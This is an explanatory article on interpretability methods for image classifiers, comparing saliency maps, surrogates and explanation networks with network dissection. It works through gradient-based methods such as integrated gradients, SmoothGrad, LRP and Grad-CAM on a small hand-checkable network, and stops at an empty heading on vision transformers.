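# Saliency maps, surrogate models and explanation networks as alternatives to network dissection

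## Deciding what to explain, an output or a unit inside the network

Saliency maps, surrogate models and explanation networks are three ways to explain an image classifier, a program that assigns a photograph to a category such as "ski resort" or "bedroom". A saliency map marks the parts of the photograph that mattered to the answer. A surrogate model is a simpler model that a researcher fits to imitate the classifier and then studies in its place. An explanation network is a second neural network trained to produce the explanation, for instance as a sentence. Network dissection, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced in 2017, instead names individual components inside the classifier according to what they respond to, such as snow or trees.

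In *Salience Maps*, a course chapter, Bau (2024) dates the need for such methods to 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet object recognition contest. Earlier models that people could read directly had meaningful inputs, such as age, heart rate and weight, and simple computations between input and output. AlexNet's inputs are pixels, which lack such meaning, and a long chain of arithmetic separates them from the answer. Any explanation therefore requires further analysis of the trained network. Some researchers summarise the computation by finding the inputs to which the output is sensitive, while others try to find meanings for the neurons inside the network.

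### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. For VGG-16, the network that the MIT group examined in 2020, the grid has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before.

In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The usual function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 that receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is positive, so the neuron's activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the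 same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is zero. Training, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's final answers are mostly right.

A convolutional layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute a weighted sum at every position. Each filter therefore outputs a map of numbers, where a high number means that the pattern the filter responds to is present at that position. Filters in later layers take the maps of earlier layers as input, so they can respond to more complicated patterns. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. The last has 512 filters, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions, and produces 100,352 activations per photograph. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron has a weight for every number in the layer below.

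Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call a filter's whole activation map a "channel" and one position in it a "neuron", while others use "neuron" for the whole filter. The dissection literature mostly uses the term *unit*, meaning one filter together with its full activation map, or one neuron in a fully connected layer.

The last layer produces one number for each class, called the class score or logit. A VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 types of scene therefore produces 365 scores. A step called softmax then turns the scores y into probabilities by the formula p<sub>c</sub> = exp(y<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(y<sub>k</sub>). A good reason to explain the score instead of the probability is that an explanation of the probability mixes evidence for one class with evidence against the others. For example, the probability of "ski resort" also rises when the score for "bedroom" falls.

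### The contrast that the authors of dissection drew

Dissection explains each unit of a trained classifier separately. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images in which the positions of many visual concepts were already known, ran them through the network, and recorded where each unit was strongly active. They then labeled each unit with the concept whose positions best matched the areas of strong activity. The procedure needs only forward passes, with no further training or gradients. The 2020 version locates the concepts with a segmentation network, which predicts the objects and materials at each position of an image. It also adds ablation, in which the researchers forced chosen units to output zero and measured how the classifier's answers changed.

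That later version, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its introduction compares the method with the three alternatives and distinguishes saliency maps, which show "where" a network looks when it makes a decision, from the paper's own study of "what" the network is looking for, and why. In measurable terms, "where" means the positions in the image on which the class score depends, and "what" means the visual concept that makes a unit active.

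They also objected to surrogates and explanation networks because both add an auxiliary model, while dissection "aims to directly interpret the internal computation of the network itself". The segmentation network in the 2020 version is an auxiliary model too, but it labels the images and was not trained to imitate or describe the classifier.

In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, first author David Bau (2021) distinguishes the two objections more clearly. He counts saliency methods among the direct ways of studying a network, since they vary the real network's input and observe its output, but objects that they don't show why the network depends on the marked region. He warns that surrogates and explanation networks are second models with their own limits and biases, and that a variable that drives a surrogate's output may have no causal role in the original. Translating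 the network into a different kind of model can also lose whatever simple organisation the original had.

The 2020 paper cited eight works for saliency maps, and seven of them propose a saliency method. Three use gradients, which measure how fast the class score changes as a number earlier in the network changes. Integrated gradients adds up the pixel gradients along a path from a neutral baseline image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM weights the maps of one convolutional layer using the gradients computed for them. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score itself backwards, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels. Meaningful perturbation and RISE both alter the image. Meaningful perturbation searches for a mask that changes the score, and RISE tries many random masks. SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a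 rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and credits each input with its average contribution over combinations of the others. The eighth citation, to a paper on matching corresponding points between images, is probably a mistake for a 2016 paper on class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. The two papers appeared at the same conference, and their first authors share a surname.

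The paper listed LIME, TCAV and a study by Koul, Fern and Greydanus as surrogates. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs in the neighbourhood of one image. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) finds a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as stripes, and measures how sensitive a class score is to movement in that direction. Koul and colleagues converted recurrent policies, which are networks with a memory that choose actions, into finite-state machines, which consist of a limited set of states and the transitions between them. The paper's only citation for explanation networks was to Hendricks and colleagues, who in 2016 trained a network to write sentences explaining fine-grained classifications, such as the species of a bird.

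The families overlap. For a photograph, LIME produces a set of important regions, so Bau treated it in 2024 as a saliency method that works through a surrogate. TCAV differs from the other surrogate methods because its linear model separates activations inside the network rather than approximating the network's outputs.

### Processing, representation and systems that explain themselves

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) classifies the field differently from the 2020 paper. It starts from the size of the networks to be explained. ResNet, a widely used classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations to classify one image. A list of them all would be a complete explanation, but no person could use it. The paper therefore judges explanations on two scales, which trade off against each other. *Interpretability* is how well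 a person can understand the description. *Completeness* is how accurately it describes the system's operation, so a more complete explanation lets a person anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

The survey classifies methods by what they explain. Explanations of *processing* describe why a particular input leads to a particular output, and the survey compares them to the execution trace of a program. Explanations of *representation* describe what information the network contains, and are closer to a description of the program's data structures. Researchers can study representation in whole layers, in single units, or in directions that combine several units. *Explanation-producing systems* are networks designed to be easier to explain. This group is broader than the explanation networks of 2020. It includes generated sentences, attention mechanisms that weight the parts of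 the input that later computation receives, and networks trained to keep separate factors in separate variables.

| Method | Place in the 2018 classification | Place in the 2020 contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Processing | Ask "where" |
| LIME | Processing | Surrogate model |
| TCAV | Representation, by direction | Surrogate model |
| Sentences of Hendricks and colleagues | Explanation-producing system | Explanation network |
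| Network dissection | Representation, by unit | Asks "what", reads the units |

The 2018 scheme is the more useful one for deciding between outputs and units because it groups saliency maps with most surrogates, as methods that explain how a network gets from an input to an output. It groups TCAV with dissection. The boundary is not clean, though, because Gilpin and colleagues also class as processing some older techniques that extract if-then rules neuron by neuron, which clearly involves examining the inside of the network.

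How a researcher can check a method also depends on what it explains. A surrogate can be run and its answers compared with the original network's. For a saliency map, the survey suggests covering each part of the image in turn and checking whether the map matches the measured changes. Checking a description of a unit requires a substitute task, such as locating the named concept in labelled images. Researchers usually ask people to judge generated sentences, or compare them with sentences that people wrote. The survey found far fewer methods under representation than under its other two headings and attributed this to the difficulty of evaluating such methods.

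### Faithfulness and plausibility

Relying on human judgement alone is risky, since an explanation can satisfy a person and be wrong about the network. Researchers in natural language processing call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the model relied on. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits the formal distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because there may be no method that can meet a yes-or-no standard.

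Suppose that every ski-resort photograph in a training set came from one agency, which prints a caption strip along the bottom edge, and that the classifier learned to rely on the strip. A saliency map that marks the snowy slope would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would mark the strip, and a person who saw it might well conclude that the saliency method was broken. Gilpin and colleagues describe the same problem for generated explanations. A reasonable sentence may hide a classifier's unreasonable rules, and when the sentence is unreasonable, either the classifier or the sentence generator could be at fault. They also cite Bernease Herman's warning that people prefer simple descriptions, so a developer who optimises for human ratings may end up with explanations that are persuasive but uninformative.

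*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, gives a strict definition of faithfulness for saliency maps. A faithful map identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A reader cannot tell whether a map meets this standard just by looking at it.

Recent experiments support treating an explanation's plausibility and fidelity as separate qualities. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined explanation-guided learning, in which developers train a classifier with attention to its explanations as well as its answers. This training improved plausibility more consistently than fidelity. One training objective made the classifier more robust when a misleading cue in the images changed, but could lower the fidelity of its explanations. The paper also cautions that a high fidelity score does not prove that the classifier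 relies on the right evidence, which applies to the caption strip.

The same doubt applies to labels on units. A unit that is active on trees may be labeled "tree", but the match could be a coincidence with no bearing on the classifier's answers. Bau and colleagues raised this concern themselves, which is why they turned units off as well as naming them.

### Network A, a classifier small enough to check by hand

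With millions of parameters it is hard to know what a faithful explanation would be. A network with two inputs removes that difficulty. Network A receives an image of two patches, with brightness x1 and x2, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It has two hidden units and one class score f:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = h1 − h2

The unit h1 equals x1, the brightness of the first patch. The unit h2 equals x1 − x2 when the first patch is brighter than the second, and zero otherwise. The score f is therefore x1 − (x1 − x2) = x2 when x1 is greater than x2, and x1 otherwise. This is the smaller of the two brightnesses, so the class can be thought of as "both patches are lit".

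| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The test image is (1, 0.5), with a score of 0.5. Swapping its patches gives (0.5, 1), which changes the activations of both hidden units but not the score, because the score doesn't depend on the order of the patches. The network computes 0.5 as 1 − 0.5 in one case and as 0.5 − 0 in the other.

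### Which question, which method

Gilpin and colleagues observed that two methods presented as solutions to the same problem may answer very different questions. It is therefore worth deciding which question to answer before choosing a method.

| What a person wants to know | Method | Form of the answer | Form of the answer for network A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pixels mattered to this output? | Saliency map | A value for each pixel or region | Two numbers, one for each patch |
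| Which simple rule gives nearly the same outputs? | Surrogate model | A linear formula, a decision tree or a state machine | A formula in x1 and x2 that stays close to f |
| Which words would justify this output to a person? | Explanation network | A sentence, sometimes with a mask | "Both patches are lit, the second one at half strength" |
| Which units took part, and what does each respond to? | Network dissection, with ablation | A concept for each unit, and the change in output without it | A description of h1 and of h2, and the score with either at zero |

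Even a question about pixels must be made specific before a method can answer it. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) found no consensus on what saliency maps are for and separated two questions that users tend to conflate, "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" The first concerns a single class, while the second is about what distinguishes two classes, so fur that raises both scores equally doesn't answer it. One way to pose the contrastive question is to explain the difference between the two class scores instead of the husky score alone.

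## Making a saliency map from the network's gradients

This kind of saliency map uses estimates of how much the class score would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation calculates these for all the pixels in one pass. Developers use backpropagation in training to work out how to adjust each weight. It starts from the output and works back through the layers, calculating how fast the output changes with each number along the way. To make a saliency map, a researcher leaves the weights as they are and continues the calculation down to the pixels.

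### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a simpler classifier, whose class score is just a weighted sum of the pixels. There the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it well for images very close to a given photograph. The weights in that approximation are the partial derivatives of the class score y<sub>c</sub>:

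w<sub>i</sub> = ∂y<sub>c</sub> / ∂x<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the value of one pixel in one colour. The map takes three steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record which ReLUs received a positive number.
2. Propagate the derivative of the class score back to the pixels. Each ReLU passes the derivative on if its input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise.
3. Take the absolute value for each colour, and keep the largest of the three as the pixel's value in the map.

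A large value marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. For network A at (1, 0.5), both hidden units are active. The score rises with h1 at a rate of 1 and falls with h2 at the same rate. The first patch feeds both units, so its derivative is 1 − 1 = 0. The second patch feeds only h2, with a weight of −1, so its derivative is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The gradient is therefore (0, 1), which means that brightening the second patch a little raises the score, while brightening the first a little doesn't change it.

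Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Their five guesses for each image did not include the correct box for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from image labels, with no object positions, so the gradient carries some information about where objects are. But the map tended to cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so the method also needed a separate colour-based segmentation step to fill in the rest.

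The user has to decide whether to keep the sign of the gradient. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the better choice depends on the images. Handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white on black, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the digit. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". For photographs, they got clearer maps by using absolute values. They also recommend capping the values at about the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map look black.

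### Gradient times input, and the problem of saturation

The gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. In a weighted sum, a pixel contributes its weight multiplied by its value, so a pixel with a large weight contributes nothing if its value is zero. The method known as gradient times input applies the same idea to a deep network:

a<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub> × ∂y<sub>c</sub> / ∂x<sub>i</sub>

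For network A this gives (1 × 0, 0.5 × 1) = (0, 0.5). The two attributions must add up to the score of 0.5 because network A consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs, with no biases (constants that a neuron adds to its sum). Most real networks have biases, so their attributions generally don't add up to the score.

Multiplying the gradient by the input makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. Pixels with the value zero never appear in the map. If zero stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background will not highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

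Gradient times input also inherits a defect of the gradient called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x no credit for the output, although x is the only input. Something similar can happen in a photograph with plenty of snow, if a little more or less snow no longer changes the score for "ski resort". In Network A, the first patch also has a gradient of zero, yet turning it black would reduce the score from 0.5 to 0.

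### Integrated gradients

To avoid relying on a single flat spot, Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the real image x:

IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [∂y<sub>c</sub>(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub>] dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. With a black baseline, the images along the path are versions of the photograph at increasing brightness. In practice the user:

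1. chooses a baseline and a number of steps m;
2. makes m evenly spaced images between the baseline and the photograph;
3. computes the plain gradient for each image and averages them;
4. multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its real value and its baseline value.

In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by 2, the difference between x and the baseline, gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole output.

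Integrated gradients works less well for network A. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), the first patch is always twice as bright as the second, so the gradient is always (0, 1). Integrated gradients therefore gives (0, 0.5), the same as gradient times input, assigning all the credit to the darker patch. The path helps with a saturated pixel only if it passes through images where the score responds to that pixel.

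Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximation within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in score between baseline and photograph, and add steps if the two don't match.

### The axioms

That check works because of one of the properties, or axioms, that Sundararajan and colleagues used to justify the method. They turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a faulty explanation from a faulty network. Altering the highlighted pixels, for example, may lower the score only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Comparing the map with a box around the object is also unreliable, because the object's surroundings can be real evidence. In one of their examples, the map for a cabbage butterfly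 also marked the leaf under it.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the image and the baseline differ in one input and have different outputs, that input gets a nonzero attribution |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | An input on which the function does not depend gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions |
| Linearity | If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs |
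| Completeness | The attributions add up to the change in output, y<sub>c</sub>(x) − y<sub>c</sub>(x′) |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions |

The plain gradient does not satisfy sensitivity (a), as the saturated example shows. It does satisfy implementation invariance, and so does integrated gradients, because it uses only gradients of the whole function. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As Bau explains, summing the attributions over the pixels gives a line integral, which equals the difference between the function's values at the two ends of the path.

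Gilpin and colleagues use "completeness" differently, to mean how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation. The attributions (0, 0.5) satisfy the axiom because they add up to 0.5, but they are far from complete in Gilpin's sense because they leave out h1 and h2.

The axioms also allow more than one method. Any path that moves steadily from the baseline to the image satisfies every requirement in the table except symmetry preservation, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that satisfies this one too. But an average over several paths can also satisfy all of them. The Shapley value is such an average, and it can give a different result from integrated gradients. For example, network A computes the function min(x1, x2). At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits the whole output to x1, the smaller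 input, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

The 2017 uniqueness claims for integrated gradients have since needed correction. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites two papers with counterexamples and offers four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out the method within a class of attribution methods. One set combines linearity, completeness and dummy with a stronger condition, symmetric monotonicity. These results don't settle whether a user should want those axioms. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cautions that a method can satisfy desirable axioms and still produce useless explanations.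 A single output has to be divided among thousands of pixels, and there are infinitely many ways to do this that add up to the correct total.

The method has nonetheless helped researchers examine a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them, which suggested that the network relied on the edges. They acknowledged that their work did not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

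### Choosing the baseline

A baseline is supposed to represent the absence of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the score. They add that it should contain no signal of its own. An adversarial image, altered imperceptibly to fool the network, could have a score of zero for "elephant" and still contain patterns that would distort the map. They used a black image as the baseline for photographs and noted that random noise would also qualify, although black may give cleaner edges.

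The choice can change the explanation completely, as network A shows for the same image, (1, 0.5):

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Change in score | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), black | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.5, 0.5), grey | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1), white | 1 | −0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| (0, 0.5), first patch black | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |

All four rows satisfy completeness. With the last baseline, the first patch gets all the credit, even though that baseline scores zero, as recommended. The baseline fails the other recommendation because its second patch is already lit. Grey looks neutral to a person but is not neutral for this network, which gives the grey baseline the same score as the image being explained.

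A pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline always gets zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the two values. Black objects therefore vanish from the map when the baseline is black, and white objects vanish when it is white, so the map reflects the choice of baseline as well as the network.

The way a file stores brightness can change the explanation. In *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of his online book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar describes a test by Kindermans and colleagues, who added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but explanations changed. Suppose someone recodes the patches of network A so that white is 0 and black is −1, and adjusts the biases to match. The test image becomes (0, −0.5). Its gradient is still (0, 1), but gradient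 times input is now (0, −0.5) instead of (0, 0.5). Integrated gradients changes in the same way if the user keeps an all-zero baseline, which now means white.

### Averaging away the noise

Plain gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered in places that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical. They tested this by adding small random amounts to a photograph's pixel values. The network still classified the photograph correctly and a person could see no difference, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably. Such changes are possible because ordinary training does not force the derivatives to vary smoothly.

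Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

M(x) = (1/n) × Σ<sub>k</sub> [∂y<sub>c</sub>/∂x at x + g<sub>k</sub>]

Each g<sub>k</sub> is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and n is the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues suggested setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. This averaging works with any other gradient method, including integrated gradients.

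For network A with σ = 0.2, the second patch is brighter than the first in about 4% of the noisy copies. In those copies the gradient is (1, 0), so the average is about (0.04, 0.96). SmoothGrad assigns the first patch a small value because the score depends on it in some nearby images.

The example also shows a weakness. The first patch is already white, so noise pushes it beyond the valid range in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add their own noise to the map. It measures this by the probability that a sample falls outside the range, which it puts as high as 12.6%.

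It is uncertain whether the smoother map is also more faithful. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad more coherent than either the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. But they had no correct maps to compare with, and looking coherent is evidence only that a map is plausible. They admitted that the speckles could be accurate if the network really does depend on scattered pixels. Bau, however, finds it hard to believe that dark pixels between bright ones don't matter, since they probably belong to the same shape.

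### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation also produces clean pictures, but by changing what happens at each ReLU in the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show which part of an image activates a given unit in a high layer, though it can also start from a class score. It fixed a failing of the deconvnet, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus for the same purpose. The deconvnet relied on max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small area, and on a record of where each maximum had been. Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without such layers, and the deconvnet produced no recognisable structure for that network's higher layers.

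The methods differ only in when a ReLU blocks the signal. The plain gradient blocks it where the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvnet ignores the forward pass and blocks any negative signal coming back. Guided backpropagation applies both rules:

| Input to the ReLU, going forward | Signal arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
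| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method doesn't require the user to choose a baseline or noise level, but its result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes. At every layer, it discards negative signals, which come from units that lower the output. In network A, it would discard everything that passes through h2.

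Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but often failed on images with a uniform background. It was also the worst at distinguishing two objects in the same photograph, such as a cat and a dog. Adebayo and colleagues later tested whether maps change when the network's weights change, and guided backpropagation failed.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

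Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the derivative with a rule for dividing up the output score. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues wanted each pixel's value to be a positive or negative contribution to the output, and the values in every layer to add up to the same total. The method doesn't need a baseline image or differentiable activation functions.

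The starting point is the class score, which becomes the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron j then divides its relevance R<sub>j</sub> among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed going forward. If input i has activation a<sub>i</sub> and weight w<sub>ij</sub>, its contribution is z<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>. With z<sub>j</sub> as the sum of the contributions plus the bias, the basic rule is:

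R<sub>i←j</sub> = (z<sub>ij</sub> / z<sub>j</sub>) × R<sub>j</sub>

Each input adds up the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds, then passes the total to the layer below by the same rule, until the process reaches the pixels. Any share that belongs to a bias is lost unless the user redistributes it.

In the previous section, one neuron's inputs contributed 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606. If that neuron's relevance is 1, the basic rule assigns its inputs relevances of 0.102, −0.012 and 0.910. The second input's relevance is negative because it lowered the sum.

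When large contributions nearly cancel, the shares of relevance become very large. A neuron with contributions of 1 and −0.99 has a sum of only 0.01, so a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 100 and −99. The epsilon rule reduces these shares by adding a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to about 9.1 and −9.0, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost.

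Another remedy is to treat positive and negative contributions separately:

R<sub>i←j</sub> = R<sub>j</sub> × (α × z<sub>ij</sub><sup>+</sup> / z<sub>j</sub><sup>+</sup> + β × z<sub>ij</sub><sup>−</sup> / z<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup>), with α + β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-weights rule, which ignores negative contributions. The name fits because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so only a positive weight can make a positive contribution. Under this rule, the example neuron would give its inputs 0.101, 0 and 0.899. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) derives this rule and several others by approximating each neuron linearly, using a different reference point for each rule.

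Keeping the signs of the relevance values can reveal evidence against a class. Bach and colleagues gave a digit classifier a handwritten 2 and explained its score for "6". The lower part of the digit received positive relevance, since a 6 also has ink there. The arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, received enough negative relevance to make the total negative. The positive-weights rule can't show such evidence.

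Users can also apply different rules to different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 for the fully connected layer and the α–β rule for the convolutional layers. This flexibility makes a map harder to interpret, because the same network and image can produce different maps depending on the rules chosen.

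The simpler rules may also add little to the gradient. Wang and colleagues report that the epsilon rule, ignoring its small stabilising number, is equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. In that case, a pixel with the value zero again gets no relevance. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the version of LRP they examined can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

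### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The remaining methods stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Their map is coarser but depends more directly on the class. Class activation mapping (CAM) applies to networks in which the last convolutional layer leads to an averaging step and then to a single layer of class scores. If A<sup>k</sup> is the activation map of unit k and w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> is the weight from its average to class c, then

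CAM<sub>c</sub>(u, v) = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> × A<sup>k</sup>(u, v)

for each position (u, v). The activation maps are the same for every class, but the weights differ. Apart from any bias, the average of the CAM over all positions is exactly the class score, so the map shows how much each position added or subtracted.

Many networks don't have this structure. In VGG-16, for instance, the fully connected layers come in between, so no single weight connects a unit to a class. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) was the solution that Selvaraju and colleagues found. It estimates the missing weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over the Z positions of each unit's map:

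α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> = (1/Z) × Σ<sub>u,v</sub> ∂y<sub>c</sub> / ∂A<sup>k</sup>(u, v)

Grad-CAM<sub>c</sub> = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup> × A<sup>k</sup>)

The user chooses a convolutional layer, runs the image through the network, and propagates the gradient of the class score back to that layer. The user then averages the gradient for each unit, sums the activation maps weighted by these averages, removes negative values with a ReLU, and enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. In a network that already suits CAM, the gradient for a unit is w<sub>k</sub><sup>c</sup>/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM gives the same pattern as CAM, apart from the scale and the ReLU.

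Suppose a layer has two units, each with a two by two map. The first unit has activations of 3 and 1 in the top row and zeros below, and an average gradient of 0.5. The second has 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 1 below, and an average gradient of −1. The weighted sum is 1.5 and −1.5 in the top row and 0 and −1 below. The ReLU sets the two negative positions to zero, so the map no longer distinguishes them, where the second unit counted against the class, from the bottom left position, where neither unit was active. Bau writes the formula without the ReLU, and a user who wants to see evidence against a class also needs to leave it out.

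The map's resolution depends on the layer used. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, each position corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square. Earlier layers may have finer grids, but their units respond to simpler patterns. Bau notes that averaging the gradients has no simple theoretical justification and that the support for it is empirical. Averaging can lose information, because a unit that raises the score at one position and lowers it equally at another gets a weight of zero and drops out of the map.

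Guided Grad-CAM restores fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the map from guided backpropagation. The Grad-CAM map selects the region for the class, but the detail inside that region comes from guided backpropagation, which is poor at distinguishing classes.

Of all the gradient methods, CAM and Grad-CAM use data closest to what dissection uses, because they add up the activation maps of individual units. But they keep only the sum, so a bright area on the ski slope would look the same whether it came from units that respond to snow, to skis or to white surfaces in general.

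### Signs of trouble in a finished map

A saliency map that looks like a line drawing of the photograph is suspect, because multiplying by the input can copy edges from the image. An edge detector would produce a similar drawing without using any information about the classifier. The network may really depend on outlines, though, so edges don't prove that the map is wrong. One simple check for gradient times input is to view the gradient without the multiplication and see whether the edges remain.

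It is also a warning sign if the map hardly changes when the user asks about a different class. Smilkov and colleagues checked for this using photographs with two recognisable objects. They made a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. Where the difference is close to zero, the maps show little that is specific to either class. This can be legitimate if the classes share evidence, as two breeds of dog share fur, but it is much harder to justify for classes as different as a monkey and a spoon.

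Methods may also disagree. In *Saliency Maps*, Molnar applied the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM to three pictures, using a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For a photograph of a dog beside a book, the network's top answer was "greyhound", with 35% probability. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad marked the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. For an octopus that the network classified as an eel with 70% probability, SmoothGrad mostly marked the animal, and the other two maps were hard to interpret. Three pictures are too few to rank the methods, and a map that looks strange may still be faithful to the network.

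### Vision transformers

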